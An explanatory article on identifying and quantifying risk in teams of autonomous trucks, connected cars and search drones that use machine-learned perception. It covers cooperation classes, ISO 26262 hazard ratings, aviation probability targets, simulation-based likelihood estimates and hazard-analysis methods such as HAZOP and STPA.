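# Identifying and reducing risk in teams of autonomous vehicles and drones that use machine learning

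## What are collaborative autonomous systems, and what do their machine-learning parts do?

A collaborative autonomous system is a group of two or more self-directing machines that share information or coordinate their actions on a common task. Examples include trucks that drive in convoy, cars that broadcast what their sensors detect, and drones that search an area together. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance, especially from human operators. In a collaborative system, what one machine perceives or plans also becomes an input to another.

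Most of these machines contain learning-enabled components, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. These components will sometimes make errors that their developers could not have listed beforehand, and communication between machines can spread the effects. If a car reports a pedestrian who is not there, cars that cannot see the spot may brake. But when a parked van blocks a car's view, a correct report from another car can alert it to a pedestrian. Cooperation can therefore raise or lower risk, which is the likelihood of a harmful event combined with the severity of its impact. The effect depends largely on what the machines exchange and who or what acts on it.

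### Three teams

A platoon is a convoy of vehicles that keep short gaps by automated control, usually with radio messages between them. The best-documented design comes from ENSEMBLE, an EU project that drove up to seven trucks of different brands together in real traffic. *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2022) describes two functions. In the support function, every truck has a driver who is responsible for all the driving, while the system keeps a gap of at least 1.4 to 1.6 seconds to the truck ahead. In the autonomous function, only the lead truck needs a driver, who guides the convoy through traffic. The automated system in each following truck steers, brakes and is responsible for that truck's safety. ENSEMBLE built only the support function.

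Others have since put driver-led convoys on the road. Truck News' *Kratos completes cross-country autonomous platooning deployment* reports that in 2026 the US defence company Kratos sent a human-driven truck and one autonomous follower, with a safety rider aboard the follower, from Charlotte to San Diego. The article doesn't give a figure for how often the rider took over, so the run is evidence that the arrangement works but only weak evidence of how safe it is.

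Trucks in a platoon exchange only a few simple messages. Under ENSEMBLE's *Platooning protocol definition and communication strategy* (2022), to join, a truck sends a request to the truck in front, which accepts or refuses. Every truck in the platoon broadcasts a control message 20 times a second. If a truck receives nothing from a neighbour for 150 milliseconds, it starts to split from that neighbour. At 80 km/h, it travels a little over three metres in that time.

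The second team is a set of cars that share detections by V2X, which is wireless communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside units or networks. Engineers call this sharing cooperative or collective perception. According to *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (Boban, Bazzi and colleagues, 2026), older V2X messages carry only the sender's own position and speed, so they help only where most road users have a radio. A collective perception message lists the objects that the sender's sensors have detected, including pedestrians and cars without radios. Under current standards, cars send these lists instead of raw sensor data, which would overload the channel. Each receiving car's own software decides what to do with the list, and no car commands another.

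Boban and colleagues reproduce results in which cars with collective perception registered 100% of objects out to 250 metres, whatever sensors they carried, while cars that relied on their own sensors never reached 100%. This measure counts only whether an object appears in the car's picture, so a car could reach 100% and still place a cyclist two metres from the true position. Boban and colleagues list positioning errors, delay and lost messages among the practical obstacles. V2X has seen only limited deployment.

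The third example is a team of several drones searching for a missing person or the first smouldering spot of a wildfire. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of 47 experts, lists wildfire detection and emergency response among the main civilian uses of drones. In this example, each drone broadcasts its position, the ground it has covered and any possible find. An operator sets the search area and decides what to do about a find, and each drone's software picks that drone's path. Butler and colleagues note that drone applications still lack standard communication protocols, so the details will differ between fleets.

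### Degrees of cooperation

The engineering body SAE International sorts such exchanges into four classes, A to D, by how much cooperation they involve. The current edition of this scheme, J3216, is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), part of an EU-funded taxonomy, reproduces the class definitions from the 2021 edition.

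In Class A, status-sharing, a machine shares its location and what it perceives. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) gives the example of a roadside unit at a crosswalk that reports an approaching pedestrian to nearby cars. In Class B, intent-sharing, the sender also shares what it plans to do, such as change lanes. The receiver has no duty to act on this plan. The definition in FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) requires everyone to keep driving competently whatever the others do.

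In Class C, agreement-seeking cooperation, machines propose plans to each other and accept or reject them. Unlike a Class B message, a Class C message can include what the sender wants *the receiver* to do, according to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025). In Class D, prescriptive cooperation, one party directs and the other complies, based on an understanding they reached beforehand. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) names road authorities and fleet operations centres as parties that may give such directions. In SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024), for example, roadside infrastructure directs automated vehicles through a merge.

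J3216 covers only road vehicles, but its classes fit drones well enough. The three teams' messages fall into these classes roughly as follows.

| Class | Truck platoon | Cars on V2X | Search drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: share status | Position and vehicle length | List of detected objects | Position, ground covered, possible finds |
| B: share intent | Flag that a truck is preparing to leave | Planned lane change | Strip of ground a drone will search next |
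| C: seek agreement | Join request and reply | Negotiated merge | Proposed and accepted division of the area |
| D: follow a prescribed plan | Split request that the truck behind must carry out | Merge under roadside direction | Strips that a ground station assigns |

One team can use all four classes within a minute, so a class describes a single message rather than a machine. The class matters for risk because it determines who can still catch a mistake. A car that receives a wrong detection can check it against its own camera. A truck that receives a Class D command is set up in advance to obey it, so a wrong command goes straight to the brakes unless the truck's designers kept a separate check.

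SAE cautions in J3216 that the document does not imply that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. This position is harder to defend for platoons, because a shorter gap leaves less time for anything except the automation to respond. ENSEMBLE's first platoon design had a gap of 0.8 seconds, about 18 metres at 80 km/h, with the driver still responsible. Willemsen and colleagues report that a preliminary safety analysis put that design in the most demanding class of automotive safety requirements, and the partners went back to the gaps that ordinary adaptive cruise control uses.

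### From sensor to motor

Each machine processes information in stages. Sensors collect raw data, and perception software uses the data to identify objects and their positions. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go next, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, braking or motor commands. Gammelli and colleagues group these stages as See, Think and Act. They stress that in real machines each part runs at its own rate on the latest data available, so the stages do not follow a strict cycle.

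In one example, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has an object detector that processes about 30 camera frames a second. Its 3D map of the surroundings updates perhaps twice a second, its path planner runs about ten times a second, and its flight controller runs about 200 times a second. At 10 metres a second, the drone can travel five metres between map updates.

Learned components are mostly near the start of this chain. Neural networks are usually used for detection in camera images, which the following trucks in a platoon also depend on. *A Novel Path Planning Algorithm for Truck Platooning Using V2V Communication* describes a design in which these trucks use radar and cameras to perceive lanes and the vehicles ahead, because satellite positioning fails in tunnels. Prediction is often learned as well. Boban and colleagues cite systems that use a car's position, heading and speed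 to forecast whether it will leave a roundabout. Planning may be learned or hand-designed. The low-level controller is commonly a feedback rule that engineers can analyse mathematically, though Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards end-to-end models that go from sensor data to actions in one step. That shift makes safety work harder, because such a model may not produce a list of detected objects that people can inspect.

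If the drone's detector misses a thin branch in a single frame, it hardly matters, because the next frame arrives a thirtieth of a second later and the tracking software can carry the object across the gap. If the detector misses the branch in every frame, the planner treats the space as free and plans a path through it, which the flight controller follows precisely. The drone hits the branch even though every part after the detector works as designed.

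A false detection can make the planner brake or swerve for an object that isn't there, which on a motorway endangers the vehicle behind. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which errors in the estimate of the current state pass into predictions, then into decisions, and finally into physical movement. In a team, errors can also enter this chain over the radio link and spread over it to other vehicles.

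### Why nobody can check a learned part line by line

The 150-millisecond rule in ENSEMBLE's protocol can be checked with ordinary software methods. The requirement is a single sentence with a number in it, so a reviewer can find the lines of code that implement it, and a tester can cut the radio signal, start a clock and see whether the truck begins to split.

A requirement such as "detect any vehicle that cuts in ahead" is hard to specify because no finite rule defines which arrangements of pixels count as a vehicle, so engineers train a network instead. The examples in the training data stand in for the specification, which leaves the required behaviour undefined in cases they don't cover. Reading the code doesn't show whether the network meets the requirement, because the code only repeats the same few arithmetic operations. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights,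 none of which corresponds to a requirement.

Butler and colleagues describe an "integration crisis" in drone fleets and give several reasons for it. Traditional engineering assembles a system from predictable parts with well-defined interfaces, but learned parts don't fit this description. A network may satisfy a constraint throughout training and violate it in a new situation. Integrators increasingly buy AI services whose workings they cannot see. Fleet coordination that works in simulation may oscillate or deadlock with real vehicles, and the number of possible joint states grows exponentially with fleet size.

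They also point out that deep learning models may return different outputs for identical inputs. This makes testing harder, but the lack of a specification seems to be the bigger problem, because without one testers couldn't check even consistent outputs.

Formal methods, which mathematically prove properties of software, can help when someone can write the property down, for instance that a commanded speed never exceeds a limit. Butler and colleagues set a timeline of five to eight years for research to extend these methods to models with many millions of parameters. Until then, most of the evidence about a detector is statistical, such as the number of errors it made on a set of test images. That evidence holds for conditions like those of the test, and it is always uncertain how closely the road or sky on a given day resembles them.

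### Kinds of uncertainty, and the limits of a design

The vocabulary for that question comes from several fields. Safety engineering contributed the terms "hazard", a state or event that can lead to harm, and "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Robotics and control engineering have long dealt with noisy sensors and imperfect models of motion. Research on cyber-physical systems, in which software and physical processes affect each other through feedback, draws on these fields, and machine learning has added its own terms.

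Khan and colleagues surveyed 186 studies of uncertainty in cyber-physical systems and found that different communities use overlapping terms in different ways. Nearly half of the studies (89) concerned uncertainty about whether a system meets its safety goals or specification. Only 24 dealt with the quality and representativeness of data, the kind of uncertainty most directly relevant to learned components. These proportions may not represent the wider research, because a filter by year and venue removed about 2,500 of the 2,960 records in the initial search, and the venue list favoured software engineering and industrial journals over the large machine-learning and robotics conferences.

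*Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in defining uncertainty, in the broadest sense, as any lack of complete, deterministic knowledge of a system. Two kinds of uncertainty recur throughout the field.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data does not remove it. When a drone tries to hold an altitude of ten metres, its barometer readings fluctuate around the true value, and another million readings from the same barometer would fluctuate just as much. A better sensor would reduce this uncertainty, so it is "irreducible", as it is often called, only with the equipment on board.

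Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more relevant data can reduce it. For example, a detector trained on very few cyclists at night has epistemic uncertainty about them. Khan and colleagues are rather hopeful that better learning can shrink this uncertainty drastically. In principle it can, but developers must first know which data are missing. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also share a cause. Khan and colleagues class uncertainty from changeable weather as aleatoric where it comes from plain variability, and as epistemic where developers modelled or tested the weather poorly.

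Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Khan and colleagues give the example of a vision model that is trained on clear-weather images and then has to work in fog. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike anything in the training data.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, airspace and speeds, in which it is designed to operate. The domain of ENSEMBLE's autonomous function is motorway driving between freight hubs on selected routes. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (2026) describes expansion one corridor at a time, each with a clearly defined domain, as the most realistic near-term path for autonomous freight.

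A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have decided it may operate, whereas its training distribution depends on the data they collected. A truck can therefore be well inside its domain, on an approved route in dry daylight, and meet an overturned trailer of a kind that appears in none of its training images.

Cooperation can also become part of the domain itself. ENSEMBLE's autonomous followers are allowed to operate only as members of a platoon. If another car cuts in and splits the platoon, a driverless truck at the rear may be outside the conditions its designers planned for, even though the road and weather have not changed. It may then have to stop in a parking area, on the hard shoulder or in its lane.

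## How is risk defined and put into numbers?

A driverless truck that loses its platoon and stops in its lane is a hazard, and its risk depends on how likely and how severe a collision would be. The 1999 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writing safety standards, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", according to Electropedia's *risk* (2013). The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), replaces the term "harmful event" with "hazardous event", which fits the stopped truck better because the stop may hurt nobody.

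ISO 31000, a guideline for managing risk in any kind of organisation, defines risk more widely, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, an effect is any deviation from what was expected, good or bad. For a haulier, a possible late delivery is therefore a risk under ISO 31000, and so is the chance that fuel will cost less than forecast. Neither is a risk under Guide 51, because neither involves harm.

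The choice of definition matters more for search drones because a search can fail without a crash. If a team covers its whole area and hits nothing but misses the lost walker, it has failed at its only objective, yet an engineer who counts only crashes would find nothing wrong. That engineer would also have to rate a drone that never takes off as safe. Someone has to decide whether a missed find counts as a harm before anyone calculates the risk.

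Vehicle safety engineers use the Guide 51 definition of risk. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) note that the automotive standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and that people judge what is unreasonable by the moral standards of their society. A calculation can estimate a risk but can't determine whether it is unreasonable.

### Rating one hazard in a platoon

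Carmakers use ISO 26262 for faults in electrical and electronic systems. ENSEMBLE's hazard analysis, *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues, 2022), gives the relationship behind its ratings:

f = E × λ

R = F(f, C, S)

Risk R is a function F of the hazardous event's frequency f, its controllability C and its severity S. The frequency depends on exposure E, the probability of being in a situation where a fault would matter, and on the equipment's failure rate λ. Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. The standard turns the function into a lookup table.

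Engineers leave λ out at this stage. They assume the fault has happened, rate its consequences, and use the rating to decide how much effort to put into preventing it.

Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, a more than 10% chance of critical or unsurvivable injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where the situation takes up more than 10% of operating time or occurs on almost every drive. In controllability class C1, at least 99% of drivers would avoid harm, and in C3 fewer than 90% would. Together, the three classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough. If none of the classes is zero, the sum of their three digits gives the level: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

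In one of ENSEMBLE's cases, the last truck of a driver-supported platoon brakes for no reason at 3.5 m/s² on a motorway. The truck and the car behind it are both travelling at 90 km/h, one second apart. If the car's driver does nothing, the car hits the truck after 3.7 seconds at a relative speed of about 46 km/h. The engineers had rated the severity of every collision S3. Cars often follow at this distance, so exposure is E4. An average driver takes 1.55 seconds to react, which leaves about 2.15 seconds to brake at a little over 4.2 m/s². The engineers judged that 99% of drivers would manage this, so controllability is C1. The digits add up to 8, which makes the hazard ASIL B.

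They also rated the same fault with the car less than a second behind. That driver has only 1.75 seconds left after reacting, 0.4 seconds less than in the earlier case, and must brake harder. But fewer cars follow so closely, so exposure drops to E3 while controllability stays at C1, and the rating falls to ASIL A. A lower rating for the more dangerous position is defensible because the situation is rarer, but the controllability class is too coarse to reflect the shorter time.

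Controllability also accounts for most of the difference between platoon designs. When a driverless follower fails to brake, severity and exposure are again S3 and E4, but nobody aboard can react, so controllability becomes C3 and the hazard is ASIL D. In the driver-supported platoon, a failure to brake was never rated above QM, because the engineers assumed an alert, trained driver and a separate emergency braking system that would always activate. Across the whole analysis, 2 of the 43 cases for the support function were rated above QM. The 208 cases for the autonomous function led to 16 safety goals, ten of them ASIL D.

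Pezzano and colleagues also assume that only one independent malfunction happens at a time, so these ratings don't cover a software fault that affects every truck at once.

Some researchers replace the classes with measured quantities. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes a model by de Gelder and colleagues that multiplies the expected values of exposure, severity and controllability. It also raises the objection that exposure depends on the automated system. This applies directly to platoons, where a truck that keeps a longer gap will probably have more cars cut in ahead of it.

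### Aviation's targets

Civil aviation regulators assign a numerical target to each class of severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) lists the targets for large aeroplanes.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect on people | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
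| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition comes from work on Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. It was impractical to analyse every failure to show that the total stayed under this figure, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The limit therefore rests partly on rough assumptions, but the FAA keeps it because aircraft built to it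 have been acceptably safe in service.

The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, even if a design meets the numerical target. If the same rule applied to driverless trucks, a truck could not rely on one camera-based detector alone to prevent a fatal crash, however good the detector's test results.

The practice of dividing up a total acceptable risk has since spread to road vehicles. Under the *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers reserve part of that total for each hazard they decide to reduce. They can also accept a risk, or change the product so that the dangerous situation becomes rarer or milder. According to the framework, this last option is usually the most effective. ENSEMBLE's return to longer gaps is an example of such a change. Drone operations have their own risk rating.

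### Getting a likelihood from simulation

ISO 26262 leaves out the failure rate, and aviation's targets are useful only to someone who can estimate it. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) offers one proposal for learned components, drawn from factory robotics. Its example is a robot arm that sorts objects from a conveyor belt beside a human operator. The arm learns the task from the operator's demonstrations and perceives objects with a camera and a learned classifier. The risk model extends RiskML, an existing risk-modelling language. The table shows the model's main elements, with a platoon example added for comparison.

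| Element | Meaning | Robot arm | Truck platoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Circumstances in which a risk exists | Person and arm work close together | A car cuts in between two trucks |
| Indicator | Sign that the situation holds | Both are in the shared space | Radar reports a third vehicle in the gap |
| Event | Change that threatens a goal | Distance between them falls below a safe limit | Distance to the car falls below a safe limit |
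| Impact | Damage to the goal | Arm may touch the person | Truck may hit the car |
| Domain feature | Measurable condition that affects what the learned part perceives | Light level, speed of the person | Rain, light level, speed of the car |
| Likelihood | Chance of the event in that situation | Estimated from simulation | Estimated from simulation |

The domain feature, an addition to RiskML, is the element that matters most for learned components. A camera image has millions of pixel values, and few of their combinations mean anything to an engineer. But an engineer can set domain features such as light level and walking speed in a simulator, measure them in a factory and write them into a rule. In the robot model, the person moves at 0 to 2 metres a second and the arm at 0.5 to 2 metres a second.

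To estimate the likelihood, an engineer first sets a range for each domain feature. A program picks values from those ranges, and a simulator runs the whole system, including the learned component, with those values. The program then checks whether the event occurred, for example whether the distance between the arm and the person dropped below the limit. There are too many combinations to try them all, so a search algorithm uses the results so far to choose conditions that bring the two closer together.

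The same group built a prototype with a simulated arm. *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) reports that the search found a violation when the belt speed rose from 0.1 to 0.5 metres a second. The arm moved faster, so it had to stay farther from the operator, whose left hand was very close to it and partly outside the camera's view.

The program then labels every run as compliant or not and fits a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that predicts the label from the domain features. In one example, the likelihood of a violation was very high when light was below 100 lux. That estimate goes back into the risk model. Engineers can respond by requiring better lighting or retraining the detector on dark scenes, then rerun the simulations to update the likelihood.

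There is a trap in this loop. A search that hunts for violations will find far more of them than normal work would produce, so the share of failed runs is not the likelihood of failure in the factory. Suppose that 40% of runs in dim light end in a violation and 0.1% of runs in good light do. If the search spends 80% of its runs in dim light, about 32% of all runs fail. If only 1% of real work takes place in dim light, the likelihood in the factory is

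0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. If retraining cuts the dim-light figure from 40% to 5%, the total falls to about 0.15%. The simulator supplies the rate for each condition, but somebody must measure in the real workplace how common each condition is.

Camilli and colleagues propose estimating likelihood from the width of the dangerous ranges of the domain features. The widths give a reasonable ranking of situations, but they become probabilities only after the same weighting. Camilli and colleagues describe a plan, and Adigun and colleagues report a simulated demonstration, so neither shows that the estimates match what happens beside a real robot arm. Estimating likelihood for a truck platoon would be even harder, because the simulator would have to reproduce several trucks, their radio messages and the drivers around them.

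### When two different risks have the same product

The simplest way to combine likelihood and impact is to multiply them. Suppose a car's detector causes needless braking once in 1,000 hours, with an impact of 1 on some scale of harm. It also fatally misses a pedestrian once in 10 million hours, with an impact of 10,000. Both products are 0.001 per hour. Over 10 million hours, a fleet of these cars would brake needlessly 10,000 times and kill one person, and by this measure the harm from the braking would equal the harm from the death.

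The equality matters in practice because engineers can often trade one error for the other. A more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but reports more that aren't there. A designer who looked only at the product would have no reason to prefer or reject a change that slightly raised one risk and lowered the other by the same amount.

Safety practice doesn't allow fewer minor failures to make up for an extra catastrophic one. The FAA's scheme, for example, sets a separate limit for each severity class. This seems right to me, partly because it is fairer to pedestrians, who gain nothing from smoother rides.

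Engineers can measure the rate of needless braking directly, because a single car driven around the clock would reach 1,000 hours in six weeks. The same car would take more than 1,100 years to reach ten million hours. If the true rate of fatal misses were one in a million hours, the product would be ten times too low, and ordinary testing would not show the error. The impact of 10,000 is also a number that somebody chose, and a different number would make the two products unequal.

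The impact score of 1 is also doubtful. Needless braking is trivial on an empty road, but ENSEMBLE's engineers put it in the highest severity class when a car was following. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) handles such variation by giving each risk two severities, for the least and the worst consequences that engineers expect. It also separates risks by context. An airbag that fires needlessly can distract a person who is driving, but in autonomous mode the only remaining hazard is the shock of the bag.

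Other measures concentrate on the worst outcomes. Value at risk is the loss that outcomes exceed only with some small chosen probability. Conditional value at risk, which comes from finance, is the average loss within that worst share of outcomes. For a loss L and a level α such as 0.999, the formula is

CVaR_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1

where VaR_u(L) is the value at risk at level u. For the two errors above, counting at most one event an hour, it gives these results.

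| Hours included in the average | Needless braking | Missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| All hours | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| Worst 1 in 10 million | 1 | 10,000 |

Conditional value at risk distinguishes the two errors only when the analyst looks further into the tail than the worst hour in 1,000. Plain value at risk does worse. At the one-in-a-million level, it is zero for the missed pedestrian because that event is rarer than the cut-off. Conditional value at risk makes a preference for avoiding disasters explicit, but it depends most on the rarest events, for which engineers have the least data.

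### Whose risk counts?

If ten drones fly together and each meets a target of one crash in 10 million hours, the expected rate for the group is about one crash in a million hours of group flight, because the drones accumulate ten drone-hours every hour. To keep the whole group at one in 10 million, each drone would have to meet one in 100 million. This divides the group's target among the drones, just as the Concorde calculation divided a target among failure conditions.

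The sum gives the expected number of crashes even if the drones' failures are linked. If all ten always failed together, the group would have only one crash event in 10 million hours, but all ten drones would crash each time. A target for the number of events would make this group look ten times safer than one whose drones fail separately, although the same number of drones would crash.

Whether risk is measured per hour or per search also matters. If one drone would take ten hours to finish a search and ten drones would take one hour, both options use ten drone-hours, so the risk per search is the same. With ten drones, the people under the flight path face a higher risk per hour, but for a shorter time. Dividing the target by ten is reasonable for a team that patrols all day but may be too strict for one that replaces a single drone on a fixed task. In both cases, adding up the drones'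 individual risks leaves out collisions between them, which a target for a lone drone would not cover.

*Functional Safety for Cooperative Systems* (Nilsson, 2013) argues that engineers should treat a platoon as one system, because a fault in it can involve several vehicles. It proposes an extra severity class and a new top level, ASIL E, which engineers could reach by using the radio link as a backup. The 2018 edition of the standard, ISO 26262, did not adopt the proposal and stops at ASIL D. *Functional Safety-Oriented Risk Analysis of Heavy Vehicle Platooning* (Mikula and Famfulík, 2026) applies that edition to communication between trucks. Under ISO 26262, a crash that kills one person and a pile-up that kills ten both fall in class S3, whereas the FAA puts an accident that kills two people in a higher class than one that kills one.

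### Does a learned component have a failure rate?

These calculations need a failure rate, but assigning one to a neural network is open to serious objection. Relays wear out, and a large batch under the same load will fail at a fairly steady rate. A neural network, whose weights don't wear out, fails when it receives an input it handles wrongly. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often such inputs occur on the road as much as on the network itself.

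Suppose a truck's detector misses a cut-in once in a million hours in dry daylight and once in 10,000 hours in rain at night. If a tenth of the truck's hours are in night rain, it misses a cut-in about once in 92,000 hours overall. If the haulier's winter schedule raises that share to three tenths, the rate nearly triples, to about once in 33,000 hours, without any change to the software.

An overall failure rate depends on the mix of operating conditions, so engineers usually state the rate for specific conditions, along with the confidence that the test data support. For example, a rate of once in 10,000 hours in night rain can stay stable even if the overall rate of once in 92,000 hours does not, and engineers can recalculate the overall rate whenever the mix changes. Statistical bounds can show how far the true rate might be from the measured one.

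The permitted failure rate also depends on how often the car meets a hazard. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) starts from a minimum average time between pedestrian accidents of a given severity, derived from Swedish injury data. Dividing the accident rate this allows by how often pedestrians appear gives the permitted failure rate per encounter. If the limit were one collision in 10 million hours and a pedestrian stepped out every 100 hours, the car could hit at most one in 100,000 of them. On a motorway where a pedestrian stepped out every 10,000 hours, it could hit one in 1,000.

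The reply works for conditions that somebody has listed. It doesn't help with an overturned trailer that appears in no training image, because nobody knows how often such things turn up or what the detector will do. Nolte and colleagues argue that this uncertainty comes from the open world and would affect a hand-written system too. They call for monitoring in the field and, in severe cases, grounding the fleet if the original assumptions prove wrong. Retraining adds another difficulty because the new weights can fail on inputs that the old ones handled, so hours of testing on the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

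The FAA already leaves some contributors to aviation risk unquantified. It does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight-crew errors, and it reserves its numerical targets for hazards that are "statistically controllable". When engineers cannot validate critical data, the FAA advises them to build extra caution into the analysis or the design, or to show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. For a driverless truck, that could mean keeping a longer following distance in rain at night until the fleet has driven enough hours in those conditions to support a shorter one.

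## How are hazards found before the machines are put to work?

Engineers have to identify night rain as a danger before they can reduce the risk with a longer following distance. This search for dangers is called hazard analysis, and engineers prefer to do it while a design is still on paper and easy to change. They can imagine each of the system's functions failing, work out when each of its commands would be unsafe, or look for conditions in which a part works as its developers built it but still gets something wrong.

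### Going through the functions

In a functional hazard assessment, standard practice in aviation, engineers list what a system has to do, imagine each function failing and rate the effect. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a team of search-and-rescue drones flying beyond the pilot's sight. The table shows four of the five functions assessed.

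| Function | Imagined failure | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight and navigation | Drone loses its position or attitude | Uncontrolled descent | Hazardous |
| Sharing planned paths | Drone broadcasts a corrupted path | Drones may collide | Hazardous |
| Power management | Drone misreports its battery charge | Battery runs out and the drone crashes | Major |
| Target detection | Detector misses the person | Less effective search | Minor |

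In this assessment, a missed person counts as a harm, but only in the severity class that aviation uses for discomfort. The target for that class is less than one miss per 1,000 flight hours, which is stricter than it looks, because a team that flies ten drone-hours for each missing person may overlook at most one person in 100. Yet the same rating lets developers build the detector to the lowest level of rigour in the assessment. Aviation's severity scale measures the harm that an aircraft causes, so it poorly suits a machine whose worst likely failure is not helping.

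Guide words make the search for hazards more systematic. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers combine each function with words such as "no", "less", "late" and "reverse". Pezzano and colleagues used twelve of these words on ENSEMBLE's platoon. When applied to the message a truck sends the one behind about how hard it is braking, "no" means the message is lost and "less" means it understates the braking. They carried both failures forward for the driver-supported platoon. "Late" was also on their list, but they did not carry a late message forward, possibly because it looks like a lost one until it arrives.

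In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects up to the whole vehicle. A radar, for example, can go silent, freeze on its last reading or report a wrong distance. Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an accident down to the events that could cause it. *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems* (Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone, 2021) includes a fault tree for a truck hitting a motorcycle that has cut into the platoon. Its four branches are a following driver who doesn't react, a collision mitigation system that doesn't brake, a platooning system that doesn't warn, and drivers who ignore the operating procedures.

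These methods work well for parts that break. An engineer can easily enter "detector misses a vehicle" in an FMEA table but has little to write under "cause", because nothing in the network has broken. The methods are also weak on accidents in which every part works as intended but the combination is unsafe.

### Going through the commands

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, addresses that second weakness. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, starts from the idea that parts can cause an accident by interacting unsafely even if none of them has failed. Engineers first name the accidents they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback through sensors. For every command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

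- the controller doesn't give it when it is needed
- the controller gives it when it is harmful
- the controller gives it too early, too late or out of order
- the controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe command and write constraints that the design must meet.

In this example, three trucks drive in convoy at 80 km/h. A person drives the front truck. The other two have no drivers and keep a gap of 0.3 seconds (about 6.7 metres at this speed), the shortest that ENSEMBLE foresaw for its autonomous function. The accident to prevent is a collision, and the hazard is a gap too short for the truck behind to stop in. The table covers the "brake" command from the middle truck's controller, which relies on radar, a learned camera detector and radio messages from the front truck.

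| Unsafe command | Cause in the learned detector | Cause that exists only because the trucks cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when a vehicle ahead slows | It overlooks a motorcycle that has cut in | The front truck slows with its engine brake, which its software doesn't report as braking, and the controller relies on the report |
| Given when the road is clear | It takes a bridge's shadow for a vehicle | The controller acts on a braking message from another platoon in the next lane |
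| Given too late | It needs several frames to confirm a half-visible car | A crowded radio channel delays the front truck's message |
| Stopped too soon | It loses the truck ahead in the spray | The front truck announces that it is leaving the platoon, and the controller stops following it while it is still in the lane |

All the causes in the last column can occur without any part failing, so an engineer who listed only part failures would probably miss them. The constraint for the last row could be that the middle truck keeps braking until its own sensors show a safe gap, even if the front truck has left the platoon.

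A short calculation shows how much a late command matters. If both trucks start at speed v with a gap g, and the middle truck starts braking τ seconds after the front truck, the gap left when both have stopped is

d = g − vτ − (v²/2) × (1/a₂ − 1/a₁)

where a₁ and a₂ are the decelerations of the front and middle trucks. With equal brakes, the last term is zero. If the middle truck braked 150 milliseconds late, which is as long a radio silence as ENSEMBLE's protocol allows, it would lose half the gap. A delay of 0.3 seconds would use up all of it.

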